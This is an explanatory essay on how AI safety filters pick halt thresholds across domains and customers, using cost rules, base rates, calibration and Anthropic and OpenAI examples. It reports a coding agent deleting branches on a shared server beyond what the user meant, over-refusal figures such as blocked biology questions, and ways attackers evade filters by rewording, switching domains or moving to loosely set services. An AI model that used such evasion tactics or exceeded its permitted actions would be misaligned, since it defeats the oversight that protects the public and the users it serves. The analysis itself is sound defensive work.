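# Should AI safety filters use different halt thresholds for different customers and domains?

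## What a halt threshold is and who sets it

An AI safety filter is a system beside or inside an AI model that detects risky requests, answers or actions and stops them. Many are themselves AI models, smaller than the one they guard. The filter gives each item a risk score, which is higher the more likely the item is to be harmful, and stops the item when the score passes a value that somebody chose beforehand, called the halt threshold. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, run such filters, partly to keep people from getting help with cyberattacks and biological weapons.

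One filter may serve a schoolchild, a hospital and a bank's security team. People disagree about whether the same threshold should apply to all of them, and whether it should apply to both questions about viruses and questions about code. The disagreement is harder to follow because "threshold" can mean several things.

### One request, from score to answer

Some requests are hard to classify. For example, someone might paste in the code of a website's login page and ask the model to find the security flaw in it. That person could be the site's developer the day before a launch, a student doing homework, or an intruder who has stolen the code.

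The filter scores the request before the model answers. In *FlexGuard*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) built a filter that gives scores from 0 to 100, and they suggest halting at 20 under strict rules, 40 under moderate rules and 60 under loose ones. Their score measures how severe the content is more than how probable harm is, but the threshold works the same way. If the login question scores 45, a strict or moderate service stops it and a loose one lets it through.

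A request that the filter stops may be refused or sent to a weaker model. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* sets out the current rules for Claude Opus 5. That model may scan source code for flaws, so the login question gets its answer. If the person had supplied a compiled program instead, or asked for an exploit (code that uses the flaw to break in), the filter might have passed the request to the less capable Opus 4.8 and notified the user. Attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning are refused without being sent to a second model. Sending a request to the weaker model makes a mistaken halt less harmful because the honest developer still gets some answer, while an attacker gets only what the older model could have given anyway.

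Models also decline requests on their own, because their makers trained them to. Anthropic's developer documentation distinguishes a halt by the filter, which reaches the customer's software as a special stop signal, from a refusal by the model, which arrives as ordinary text.

Anthropic's first filters scored the prompt and the answer separately, so they could miss answers that look harmless without the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that closes much of this gap. It scores the prompt first, then keeps scoring the answer together with the prompt as the model writes. A halt can therefore come before the answer begins or partway through it. Material the user never typed can also trigger the filter, because the checks cover files, search results and stored memory, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your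 conversation with Fable models*.

For agents, which are models that run commands on a computer by themselves, the filter scores actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches" (branches are parallel versions of the code). The agent started deleting branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. The filter is designed to refuse that deletion and give the agent a reason, so the agent can look for a safer route. The agent stops and a human takes over only after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. If every halt ended the session, one mistake late in a long task could waste hours of work.

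A single filter often has more than one threshold. In the system that Cunningham and colleagues ran on live traffic, a first check that used very little computing sent about 5.5% of exchanges to a slower second check, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%. The first check can use a low threshold because sending an exchange on by mistake only takes some extra computing.

### Two errors and a base rate

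A false halt is a harmless request that the filter stops. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports an extreme example in which the question "What is protein?" made Claude Fable 5 hand over to a weaker model, a fault Anthropic later fixed. A missed harm is a harmful request that the filter lets through. The number of each depends partly on the base rate, which is the share of requests in a group or domain that are harmful.

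Suppose 10,000 requests arrive and 100 of them are harmful, a base rate of 1%. The figures below are invented.

| Filter and threshold | Harmful, stopped | Missed harms | False halts | Harmless, answered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Old filter, 60 | 60 | 40 | 50 | 9,850 |
| Old filter, 40 | 80 | 20 | 200 | 9,700 |
| Old filter, 20 | 95 | 5 | 990 | 8,910 |
| Better filter, 40 | 90 | 10 | 100 | 9,800 |

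Lowering the old filter's threshold from 60 to 20 prevents 35 missed harms but adds 940 false halts. Whoever sets the threshold is deciding how many false halts to accept for each missed harm prevented. At a threshold of 40, the better filter misses fewer harms and makes fewer false halts than the old one, which no change to the old filter's threshold could have achieved.

Real systems behave the same way. Anthropic reports that the first stage of the coding agent's filter wrongly stopped 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding a second stage, which re-examines whatever the first one flags, cut false halts to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The 17% figure is based on 52 recorded actions, about nine of which were missed, so the true rate could easily be somewhat higher or lower.

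The evidence on the other kind of change, a better filter, comes from paid testers who tried to break several versions. Cunningham and colleagues counted 0.01871 serious vulnerabilities per thousand attempts against the older version and 0.00505 against the newest. Refusals on ordinary traffic also fell, from 0.073% to 0.050%. The newest version's vulnerability rate is weak evidence because it rests on a single finding in about 198,000 attempts, but two intermediate versions also did better than the old one on both measures. Refusals have also fallen over a longer period. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma and colleagues found that their first deployable version added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on 5,000 sampled conversations, or about nineteen extra refusals.

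In their tests, Cunningham and colleagues usually set the threshold by deciding what share of chats they were willing to halt, 0.1% of a public collection called WildChat, and then finding the score that produced that rate. A threshold chosen this way depends on the traffic used to choose it, and a hospital's traffic is very different from WildChat.

The base rate matters for what a halt means. Write *b* for the base rate, *s* for the share of harmful requests that the filter stops and *f* for the share of harmless requests that it stops. Then

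share of halts that hit a harmful request = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

At a threshold of 40, the old filter stops 80% of harmful requests (*s*) and about 2% of harmless ones (*f*), so 80 of its 280 halts are correct, or 29%. In a group where only one request in a thousand is harmful, the same filter would stop 8 harmful requests and about 202 harmless ones out of 10,000, so fewer than 4% of its halts would be correct. People in that group would reasonably find the filter absurd, even though it treats their requests the same as everyone else's.

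Providers rarely publish false-halt rates by domain, but Anthropic's billing rules are indirect evidence of how they differ. *Refusals and fallback*, an Anthropic guide for developers, states that the company charges for halts before any output in some domains, including biology, because it measures few false positives there. It does not charge for such halts in cybersecurity. This most likely means that halted cybersecurity questions are more often innocent than halted biology questions.

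### Cutoff, policy and model

When a customer asks for "a looser threshold", the provider can change any of three things, and they do not substitute for one another.

The halt threshold can be changed, for example from 40 to 60, without changing the filter or its definition of harm.

A developer can change the policy, meaning what the filter treats as harmful. In cybersecurity, Anthropic gave Opus 5 the same safeguards as the more capable Fable 5, except that Opus 5 may look for flaws in source code. That difference determines whether the filter halts the login question. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company rewrote the rules behind its biology filter and retrained the filter on them, and biology halts fell by about 85% in its tests.

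A provider can also supply a different model, one trained to refuse less. The clearest evidence that this is separate from changing the filter comes from OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), which announced two levels of access for approved security workers. OpenAI measured how often its models would carry out a set of advanced hacking requests. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model, completed 1.5% of them with the filter on and 2.0% with it removed, so the filter made little difference to its results. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%. However, the test leans towards requests that a general model refuses by itself, and OpenAI says that its filters block legitimate defensive work. Removing the filter therefore probably matters more for everyday security tasks than the half-point gain suggests.

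Moving a filter's cutoff is a poor way to imitate a new policy. Ding and colleagues tested existing filters under strict, moderate and loose definitions of harm, choosing a new cutoff for each. They measured performance by F1, a score out of 100 that falls when a filter misses harmful items or flags harmless ones. On user prompts, the filter Qwen3Guard scored 83.0 under the strict definition and 67.1 under the loose one. Part of that drop occurred because harmful items made up half of the test under the strict definition but about a quarter under the loose one, and F1 tends to fall as harmful items get rarer. But FlexGuard, which its makers had trained to grade severity, fell only from 84.0 to 78.3 on the same items. A filter trained only to separate safe from unsafe items seems to have trouble ranking the items within each group.

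### Who can set each of them

The provider controls all three. Anthropic sets safeguards separately for each model and each policy category, and OpenAI sorts its models' rules by authority. In OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, help with making a bomb falls under hard rules that no customer can override, while the rule against abusive language is a default that a user can override by asking for a roast.

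A tenant is one of the customer organisations that share a provider's service. What tenants may set varies by product. A company that builds on Claude through its programming interface cannot move the cutoff, but it can choose which permitted model takes over after a halt. Microsoft's Azure lets tenants pick a severity level. In Anthropic's coding agent, part of the filter's instructions is the same for everyone, and tenants fill in which servers they trust, what to block and what to exempt. Anthropic warns in its settings guide that an individual developer's exception can override an organisation's "soft" block, and that only a block in the centrally managed permissions is final.

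Governments can also impose rules on providers. On 12 June 2026 the US government put export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order required the company to keep foreign nationals out. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it applied the restriction to everyone, suspending both models until the end of the month. Fable 5 returned with a new filter that stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more innocent coding requests. Anthropic added this filter even though its tests had found that weaker public models could reproduce the results the Amazon researchers had reported.

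End users mostly control what happens after a halt. They can reword the request, or turn off automatic switching so that the conversation pauses instead of moving to a weaker model. Some can also apply for verified access, a looser threshold for people whose identity and purpose the provider has checked. There is a case against giving users much more control than this. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected a coding agent's commands one at a time, with one plainly dangerous command planted among them. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time and the filter caught it 89% of the time. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than a real developer, so the gap may be smaller in practice, but it would have to shrink by more than 75 percentage points for the humans to do better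 than the filter.

### Uniform rules or varied ones

The case for uniform rules starts from equal protection. A missed harm usually injures someone outside the conversation, and that person is no safer because the request came from a well-regarded customer. Uniform rules are also easier to oversee, because an auditor can test one threshold for everyone. If a thousand tenants each have their own settings, the auditor needs closer to a thousand tests, and an attacker needs to find only the loosest setting. Ding and colleagues, who built an adjustable filter, concede that such a tool could be used for censorship or help people probe for its limits.

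People's needs and the risks they pose differ, so a single threshold cannot suit everyone. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many security workers meet high refusal rates across the leading models, so a rule meant to stop attackers also slows defenders. Ding and colleagues point out that X allows consensual adult content if it is labeled, while some Reddit communities restrict it. Similarly, when a coding agent sends code to a given server, that may be routine at one company and a leak at another, and the provider cannot know which without asking the company.

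People disagree partly about what should be uniform. Anthropic wants regulation to apply equally to every frontier developer, and it sells one underlying model as Fable 5 to the public and as Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, to a small set of trusted partners. These positions are compatible because equal rules between companies do not require equal thresholds within one. The choice is harder within a single service. If one group's base rate of harmful use is ten times another's, halts at the same threshold will be justified at very different rates in the two groups, and equalising those rates generally requires different thresholds.

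## Setting a threshold for each domain

Because base rates differ, halts at the same threshold can be mostly right in one group and mostly wrong in another. To choose a threshold, a provider has to consider both the base rate and how bad each kind of mistake is. Stopping a student's question about cell division does far less damage than helping someone grow a dangerous virus.

### The cost rule

Call the cost of a false halt C_false and the cost of a missed harm C_miss, and let *p* be the probability that a particular request is harmful. If the filter lets the request through, the average cost is *p* × C_miss. If the filter stops it, the average cost is (1 − *p*) × C_false. Stopping is cheaper when the first number is larger than the second, and rearranging that gives

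halt when *p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

Suppose we assign a loss of 1 to a false halt and 99 to a missed harm. The threshold is then 1 / (1 + 99), or 1%. Only the ratio matters, so the losses can be in dollars or any other unit. If a false halt interrupts a long job that somebody has to restart, we might assign it a loss of 10 instead, which raises the threshold to 10 / (10 + 99), or about 9%. If a request has a 5% chance of being harmful, the filter should stop it in the first case and answer it in the second.

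A filter with a 1% threshold will stop requests that are 98% likely to be harmless, even if its probabilities are exactly right. The people who sent them will think the filter made a mistake, while a provider that accepts the maker's assumptions about how bad false halts and missed harms are will think it worked. A complaint about a false halt can therefore be about the filter's accuracy or about those assumptions, and a more accurate filter only fixes the first problem.

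A single threshold would be right for every domain only if a missed harm were equally bad, relative to a false halt, in all of them. Suppose a missed harm is as bad as 99 false halts in coding and 9,999 in biology, and the filter checks a request in each domain that has a 0.5% chance of being harmful. Allowing the coding request is as bad, on average, as about 0.5 false halts, and stopping it is as bad as about 1, so the filter should allow it. Allowing the biology request is as bad as about 50, so the filter should stop it. A shared threshold would allow both requests or stop both, so one of the two decisions would be wrong.

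C_miss and C_false both measure harm relative to what would have happened otherwise. If an attacker could find the same answer with a search engine, a halt prevents almost nothing, so C_miss is close to zero. C_false is also close to zero when the innocent user gets a nearly equivalent answer from another model.

### One standard, two cutoffs

The base rate affects *p*, the probability that a given request is harmful, but it is not a term in the rule and does not change the threshold.

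A 10% probability that a request is harmful means odds of 1 to 9, or one harmful request for every nine harmless ones. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a particular request is harmful are the base-rate odds multiplied by the weight of the evidence, which is how many times more often harmful requests look like this one than harmless requests do.

A request might score 10% on a service where 1% of traffic is harmful. The base rate gives odds of harm of 1 to 99 and the score gives odds of 1 to 9, so the evidence in the request has multiplied the odds by 11. On a service where 0.01% of traffic is harmful, the same request starts at odds of 1 to 9,999, and multiplying by 11 gives 11 to 9,999, or about 0.11%. If both services apply the same 1% threshold, the first should stop the request and the second should answer it.

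If the second service installs the first one's filter, the filter will still output 10%. To apply the same standard, the second service has to move its cutoff on that raw score. A request there has a 1% chance of being harmful if its evidence multiplies the odds by 101, and such a request would score about 50% on the first service.

| | False halt costs 1, missed harm 99 | False halt costs 10, missed harm 99 |
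|---|---:|---:|
| Threshold on the true probability, both services | 1% | 9.2% |
| Cutoff on the raw score, base rate 1% | 1% | 9.2% |
| Cutoff on the raw score, base rate 0.01% | 50.5% | 91.1% |

"The same threshold for everyone" can mean the same cutoff on the raw score or the same tolerated probability of harm. A provider cannot offer both where base rates differ. The same tolerated probability is closer to what people usually want from a uniform rule, because it sets the same limit on risk for every request.

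Correcting the score for the base rate alone works only if a request is equally strong evidence of harm in both places, and often it isn't. A request for working attack code is strong evidence on a homework service, where honest students rarely ask for it. It is weak evidence at a company that tests other firms' defences, where honest staff routinely ask for it. The rule also requires a calibrated score, meaning that about 10% of the requests scored 10% are harmful.

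### Four categories of cybersecurity

Anthropic has described how it designed the filters on Claude Fable 5, so we can compare a real system with the rule. After the June export controls ended, Anthropic published a list that sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What the filter was meant to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
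| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Block, until Anthropic can limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, but still block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, patching, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, with some false halts |

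The categories depend on the severity of a missed harm at least as much as on its probability. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, such as methods for evading antivirus software, but it blocks them because they appear so often in real attacks and can do so much damage. A high C_miss lowers the threshold enough to halt requests that are probably innocent.

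High-risk dual use is harder because a hired tester and an intruder may type exactly the same request. The text then gives almost no evidence of which of them sent it, so every such request has roughly the same probability of being harmful, which is the base rate. Under the cost rule, the filter should stop all of these requests if the base rate is above the threshold and none otherwise. Anthropic makes this block depend on knowing who is asking because information from outside the conversation might separate the tester from the intruder, which moving the threshold cannot do.

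Anthropic follows the idea that C_miss counts only the extra harm when it deals with software flaws. It wanted Fable 5 to be blocked from finding flaws that no other widely available model can find, and was much less worried about flaws that many models can find, since defenders gain from having those fixed. The right threshold therefore depends on what competitors have released. As other models catch up, it may become right to answer a request that should have been halted a few months earlier.

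Anthropic also added what it calls a safety margin. It knowingly set the filter to stop requests that were likely to be harmless, so only those that look very clearly safe get through. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic expected this to frustrate users but accepted that so it could offer the model's other abilities widely.

The cost rule explains part of the decision. Fable 5 could do more damage than earlier models, so C_miss was higher and the rule gives a lower threshold. Anthropic's other reason is that the margin acts as a buffer. Someone who tricks the filter slightly may get only an answer that belongs in the margin, which is probably harmless. According to Anthropic, the bypass that outside researchers reported in June produced only answers of this kind. The cost rule doesn't account for the buffer because it treats the attacker's wording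 as fixed.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the version released on 1 September, reports that the company kept the margin wide because the new model is better at hacking. It also changed the policy, so it still expected significantly fewer false halts than Fable 5 had at launch. Like Opus 5, Fable 5.1 may search source code for flaws but not compiled programs, because Anthropic thinks searching those more often helps attackers. The new policy also stops fewer requests for ordinary defensive work, such as patching known flaws or responding to an attack.

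The size of the improvement is less certain than the headlines suggested. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. MacRumors (2026) describes the same cut as 60% fewer false positives for users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. These quantities differ because interventions include correct halts as well as false positives. If 10 of every 100 interventions were correct and the filter kept all 10, a fall to 40 interventions would mean that false halts fell from 90 to 30, or by two thirds. If the filter instead let some attackers through, part of the 60% reduction would come from missing real harms.

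Anthropic's own test of defensive coding has a related weakness. Anthropic took traffic from older models, used a language model to identify the purely defensive sessions, and counted how many of those the filter blocked. Fable 5.1's filter blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5's, though still more than Opus 5's. But if the language model misclassified a well-disguised attack as defensive work, letting that attack through would have counted as an improvement.

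### Biology, from a near-total block to a narrower one

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it sent most requests about biology and chemistry to the weaker Opus 4.8. On earlier models, it had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. Anthropic was no longer confident that this narrow block was enough, partly because well-resourced groups might want the model's help and partly because the model had become much better at real scientific work. In one test, the model had no special training but did better than purpose-built software at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. That skill is useful in gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

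C_miss was highly uncertain. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the June models treats the model as able to help with known biological and chemical weapons, but judges that it is not yet able to help in the same way with new ones. It calls this judgment much less clear than for earlier models and adds that the version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

In August, Anthropic explained that it had initially blocked almost all biology because misuse could be catastrophic, and because a broad filter let it release the model weeks or months earlier while it developed a narrower one. Zvi Mowshowitz defends the choice from the user's side in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The launch filters fired about 5% of the time, and he argues that the practical alternative was using the weaker model all the time.

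That argument is fairly strong for a typical user in June. It is weaker for a biologist, who got little benefit from the release in their own field because the filter fired on nearly everything. It also gets weaker with time, since it justifies a crude filter only until a better one is available.

An update on 7 August cut biology fallbacks (handovers to a weaker model) by about 85%. It let Fable 5 interpret lab results, explain symptoms, teach biology and do more to help clinicians. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, so Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

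A filter can halt 85% fewer biology requests without loosening its threshold. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one biology request in 10,000 is harmful and that missing a harmful request is as bad as 20,000 false halts. The filter should then halt any request with more than about a 0.005% chance of being harmful. If it cannot tell biology requests apart, it has to give each a 0.01% chance, so it halts them all. Now suppose it can recognise everyday health and school questions, which make up 85% of biology requests and are harmful only once in a million. About one in 1,500 of the remaining requests must then be harmful. The filter should answer the first group and keep halting the second. Halts fall by 85% at the same threshold, and fewer than 1% of the harmful requests get through.

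Something like this probably happened, since Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules and retrained it, and did not describe accepting more risk. But a looser standard could have produced the same 85%, and only the rate of missed harms would show which explanation is right.

Axios repeats the 85% figure in its September article on Fable 5.1. This is most likely the August cut, not a new one, because the Fable 5.1 system card states that the model has the same biology safeguards as Fable 5.

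### How many harmless questions, and how many misses

Benchmarks are useful for checking for false halts because almost every halt on a test question is a false one. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, collects results that several independent testers got in June, before Anthropic loosened any of its filters.

Artificial Analysis, which combines ten tests into one index, found that Fable 5 passed about 8% of tasks to Opus 4.8, most of them science questions. Vals AI, another testing company, found that the filter stopped nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks for agents, it stopped about 35%. Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions, a lower rate because ordinary traffic contains far less science than the benchmarks do. An average across all sessions is therefore a poor guide to the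 rate in any one domain.

Vals AI also measured how these halts affected Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When Opus 4.8 answered the questions that the filter had stopped, the combined system got 93.18% right and ranked second among all models. When Vals AI counted each stopped question as a failure, the score fell to 55.56%, in 94th place. On about 38% of the questions, then, the filter stopped Fable 5 and the weaker model gave the right answer. A company that had not enabled the automatic switch to Opus 4.8 would have lost more than a third of its answers, while a student using the switch would hardly have noticed the halts. On Vals AI's overall index of practical business tasks, the two scoring methods gave nearly the same result, 75.14% and 74.92%.

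Switching models does more harm in long tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, and the system passed 17.6% of those that the filter diverted to Opus 4.8. The diverted tasks may have been harder, so the gap of about five points is only a rough estimate of the loss. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* also reports that some users' sessions stopped mid-task, which is worse than a slightly weaker answer.

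Anthropic has published much less about missed harms than about false halts, and no comparable figures. In its August announcement, it said the new biology filter "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but did not say how often the filter missed such content before or after the change. Without those rates, an outsider cannot calculate how many additional missed harms, if any, the 85% cut caused.

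The evidence for cybersecurity is better. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1's filter on a collection of harmful requests and measured recall, the share of those requests that the filter flags. It reports that the filter fully saturated the test, meaning it missed none or almost none of them. But the collection was Anthropic's own, and a filter usually does best on the kinds of attack its makers have already thought of.

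Outside testers got similar results when they tried to get around the filter. Gray Swan, a security company, used an automated attacker that sought answers to 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use ones. It got useful information on two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones. Zero out of 100 is a good result, but 100 questions are too few to rule out a 3% miss rate, because a filter that misses 3% of such attacks would also produce that result about one time in twenty. Whether 3% is acceptable depends on C_miss, and for a catastrophic harm it might well be too high.

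None of these tests measures how often harmful requests get through in real use. That rate is hard for any provider to measure because a missed harm looks like an ordinary conversation until someone notices it. False halts are easier to count because users often complain about them. A provider that responds mainly to what it can count will tend to loosen its filters over time, even if neither kind of error has become more or less harmful.

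### What the user gets instead

The GPQA result shows that a user can lose almost nothing or the whole answer to the same halt. People's reactions also depend on how a refusal is worded. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 people judged 3,840 chatbot responses. Each participant asked two questions of each of four chatbots, imagining an innocent motive for one question and a malicious motive for the other. For instance, a request for classic jokes might come from someone compiling a coffee-table book or someone looking for material to offend people.

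The chatbots answered in one of five ways: a full answer, a bare refusal, a refusal with an explanation, a refusal that suggested a safer topic, or what Zheng and colleagues call partial compliance. In partial compliance, the chatbot gave general information without details a person could act on and never mentioned refusing. Participants liked full answers best and bare refusals least. Partial compliance lowered ratings such as helpfulness, satisfaction and willingness to use the chatbot again less than half as much as a bare refusal did. The motive participants imagined made very little difference.

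If the study is right, wording refusals more gently can by itself roughly halve C_false. In the earlier example, a false halt counted as 10 and a missed harm as 99, which gave a threshold of about 9.2%. Halving C_false to 5 lowers the threshold to 5 / 104, or 4.8%, so the provider can justify refusing more often.

There are good reasons not to rely heavily on that number. Zheng and colleagues measured how people felt about prepared replies to single questions, and the participants were all Americans recruited online who had nothing at stake. A nurse who gets a deliberately vague answer about a drug may feel better treated than one who gets a refusal, yet be worse off because nothing tells the nurse to look elsewhere. The study also did not test switching to a weaker model, which probably harms the user less than partial compliance does, because the user gets a real attempt at the answer and,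 in Anthropic's apps, a notice that the model has changed.

Having a weaker model available also raises the number of thresholds from one to two. Suppose that a harmless user loses 1 unit when the weaker model takes over and 10 from a refusal. Suppose also that a harmful request does 99 units of harm if the strong model answers it, 9 if the weaker one does, and none if it is refused. If *p* is the probability that a request is harmful, switching to the weaker model beats answering with the strong one when *p* × 90 > (1 − *p*) × 1, or when *p* is above about 1.1%. Refusing beats switching when *p* × 9 > (1 − *p*) × 9, or when *p* is above 50%. The provider should therefore use the strong model below 1.1%, the weaker model between 1.1% and 50%, and refuse above 50%. Without the weaker model, the provider would refuse everything above a single threshold of 9.2%. Adding it gives requests between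 1.1% and 9.2% a slightly worse answer, and gives those between 9.2% and 50% an answer instead of a refusal.

This supports Anthropic's decision to combine a wide safety margin with automatic switching. That threshold makes sense when a halt causes little disruption, but when a company reaches Fable 5 through the programming interface, its users get no answer after a halt unless the company has turned switching on. Anthropic could give those companies a higher threshold, but turning switching on by default would be simpler and would not let more attackers reach the strong model.

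### Can anyone put a price on a catastrophe?

Some people will object that nobody has the number needed to apply the rule. A pandemic started on purpose could kill millions, and no figure for how many annoyed students would equal that harm seems defensible. Treating the harm as infinite does not help, because the threshold then falls to zero and the filter must stop every request that has any chance of being harmful, which nobody who runs a public model accepts.

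Any threshold implies a judgment about how bad a missed harm is relative to a false halt, even if nobody states it. Rearranging the rule gives that ratio: C_miss / C_false = (1 − *t*) / *t*, where *t* is the threshold. A threshold of 1% treats a missed harm as being as bad as 99 false halts, and a threshold of 0.01% treats it as being as bad as 9,999. If one biology request in a million is harmful, then blocking all of biology with a filter that cannot rank the requests treats a missed harm as being at least as bad as 999,999 false halts. People who could not have come up with that number may still be able to judge whether it is absurdly high or low.

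C_miss is the cost of answering one harmful request, which is much smaller than the cost of the disaster it could contribute to, because most people with bad intentions fail and most answers would not have made the difference. If an attack would do $10 billion of damage and one answer to a malicious user has a one-in-a-million chance of making it happen, the expected cost of that answer is $10,000. If a false halt costs $1, the threshold is about 0.01%. The one-in-a-million figure is a guess, and if it is wrong by a factor of ten, so is the threshold. But many requests will be far enough from the threshold that such an error won't change the decision.

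The objection is stronger when it concerns probabilities. A threshold of 0.001% is only meaningful if the filter can tell a request with a 1 in 100,000 chance of being harmful from one with a 1 in 10,000 chance. To check that it can, someone would have to examine about a million requests with the lower score to find around ten harmful ones, and recognise them as harmful. For rare catastrophic misuse, no provider is likely to have enough confirmed cases, so scores this low are mostly extrapolation.

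A provider in that position has reason to stop relying on fine differences in score and to block defined kinds of content outright, as Anthropic does with prohibited cyber uses and with virology. The cost rule still helps to decide how broad those categories should be. The provider should estimate C_false as carefully as C_miss, because in biology C_false includes delayed medicines as well as irritated users. Anthropic thinks AI's greatest opportunity is in biology and medicine, which implies that its block on virology gave up substantial benefits.

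### Attackers who adapt

The rule also assumes that people send the same requests whatever the threshold is, but attackers reword theirs. Anthropic notes that sophisticated attackers already make dangerous biology requests look like ordinary research.

The invented filter from earlier received 10,000 requests, 100 of them harmful. Lowering its threshold from 40 to 20 cut missed harms from 20 to 5 and added 790 false halts, or about 53 for each missed harm prevented. If a missed harm is as bad as 99 false halts, the lower threshold is worthwhile. But suppose half of the attackers whom the filter stops get through on a second try. Missed harms then fall only from 60 to about 52.5, which means about 105 added false halts for each one prevented, and the lower threshold is no longer worthwhile. A provider that tightens its threshold in response to determined attackers may therefore mainly penalize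 people who do not try again.

In the example, a second try is as likely to succeed under the strict threshold as under the loose one. Anthropic's buffer argument depends on it being less likely to succeed under the strict one. Suppose an attacker can lower a request's score by 30 points without making it useless, but not by 40. A request that started at 65 can then get under a threshold of 40 but not one of 20. In that case, attackers' ability to adapt is a reason to set a stricter threshold.

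The evidence somewhat favours Anthropic on broad attacks. Outside testers found no universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, in more than 1,000 hours of testing before the June launch. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test. These results also do not separate the effect of the wide margin from the effect of a better filter, so they do not show how much wider the margin had to be.

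Attackers can move between domains too. If the coding threshold is looser than the biology threshold, someone with a question about altering a virus can ask for a program that computes the answer. Setting each threshold only by the harm that wrong decisions cause in that domain would miss this. When a request belongs to two domains, the filter should apply the stricter threshold, even though this will halt requests from some honest programmers who work in biology.

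Attackers can exploit the base-rate correction in the same way. Suppose a service gets a looser cutoff because only 0.01% of its traffic is harmful. If attackers find out and move there until the share reaches 1%, the request that had a 0.11% chance of being harmful now has a 10% chance, and the filter still lets it through. A provider that sets cutoffs by base rate therefore has to keep measuring it. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests and partly to find false halts. Stored traffic makes it possible to measure the base rate, but someone still has to decide which requests were harmful.

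## Checking that a risk score means the same everywhere

The cost rule compares a threshold with the probability that a request is harmful. If 30% of the requests that a filter scores at 10% are actually harmful, even a carefully chosen threshold will produce bad decisions. A provider can check for such errors by having people label a sample of traffic as harmful or harmless, then comparing the scores with the labels.

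### Right on average, wrong in both domains

Suppose a filter gives each of 10,000 requests a risk score of 10%, and 1,000 of them turn out to be harmful. The score is accurate for the group as a whole, but splitting the requests by domain could show that it is too high in some domains and too low in others.

| Requests with a score of 10% | Number | Harmful | Actual rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Domain A | 8,000 | 400 | 5% |
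| Domain B | 2,000 | 600 | 30% |
| Both | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% |

A provider that gives a false halt a weight of 10 and a missed harm a weight of 99 should halt any request with a risk score above 9.2%, so it halts all 10,000 requests. That is right for domain B but wrong for domain A, where halting stops 7,600 harmless requests, a loss of 76,000, and answering would let 400 harms through, a loss of 39,600. If the provider's weights implied a threshold of 20% instead, it would answer every request, and the mistake would be in domain B.

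Correcting the faulty score avoids the conflicts that can arise if the provider keeps it and sets a separate cutoff for each domain. Separate cutoffs work when every request belongs to only one group. But a request can be in domain A, written in French and sent from a new account, and those three groups may have different cutoffs.

### How accurate filters' probabilities are

AI models used as filters tend to be overconfident, meaning they are right less often than their probabilities imply. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found this in tests of nine open-source filters from Meta, NVIDIA and others. Calibration was especially poor when users attempted jailbreaks, and it also depended on which model wrote the answer the filter was checking. A provider that replaces its main model may therefore need to recalibrate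 its filter, even if the filter itself hasn't changed.

In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested six general-purpose language models and four dedicated filters on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful. To measure calibration, Hu sorted each model's verdicts into bands by confidence, compared the average confidence in each band with the share of correct verdicts, and averaged the gaps. The average gap ranged from 12.7 to 36.8 percentage points for the general-purpose models. The dedicated filters did better, averaging about 13 points on tests that did not overlap with their training data.

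A simple correction called temperature scaling cut the error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 across the six general-purpose models. It divides the logarithm of the odds by one fitted number, which pulls extreme probabilities towards 50%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the most overconfident model, the best divisor was 9, which turns a score of 99% into about 62%.

Hu notes that this changed none of the models' verdicts, because each verdict depended on whether the score was above 50%, and a score of 50% stays the same. But a provider with a low threshold would see large changes. With a divisor of 9, a raw score of 1% becomes about 38%, so a filter with a 10% threshold would start halting requests it used to allow.

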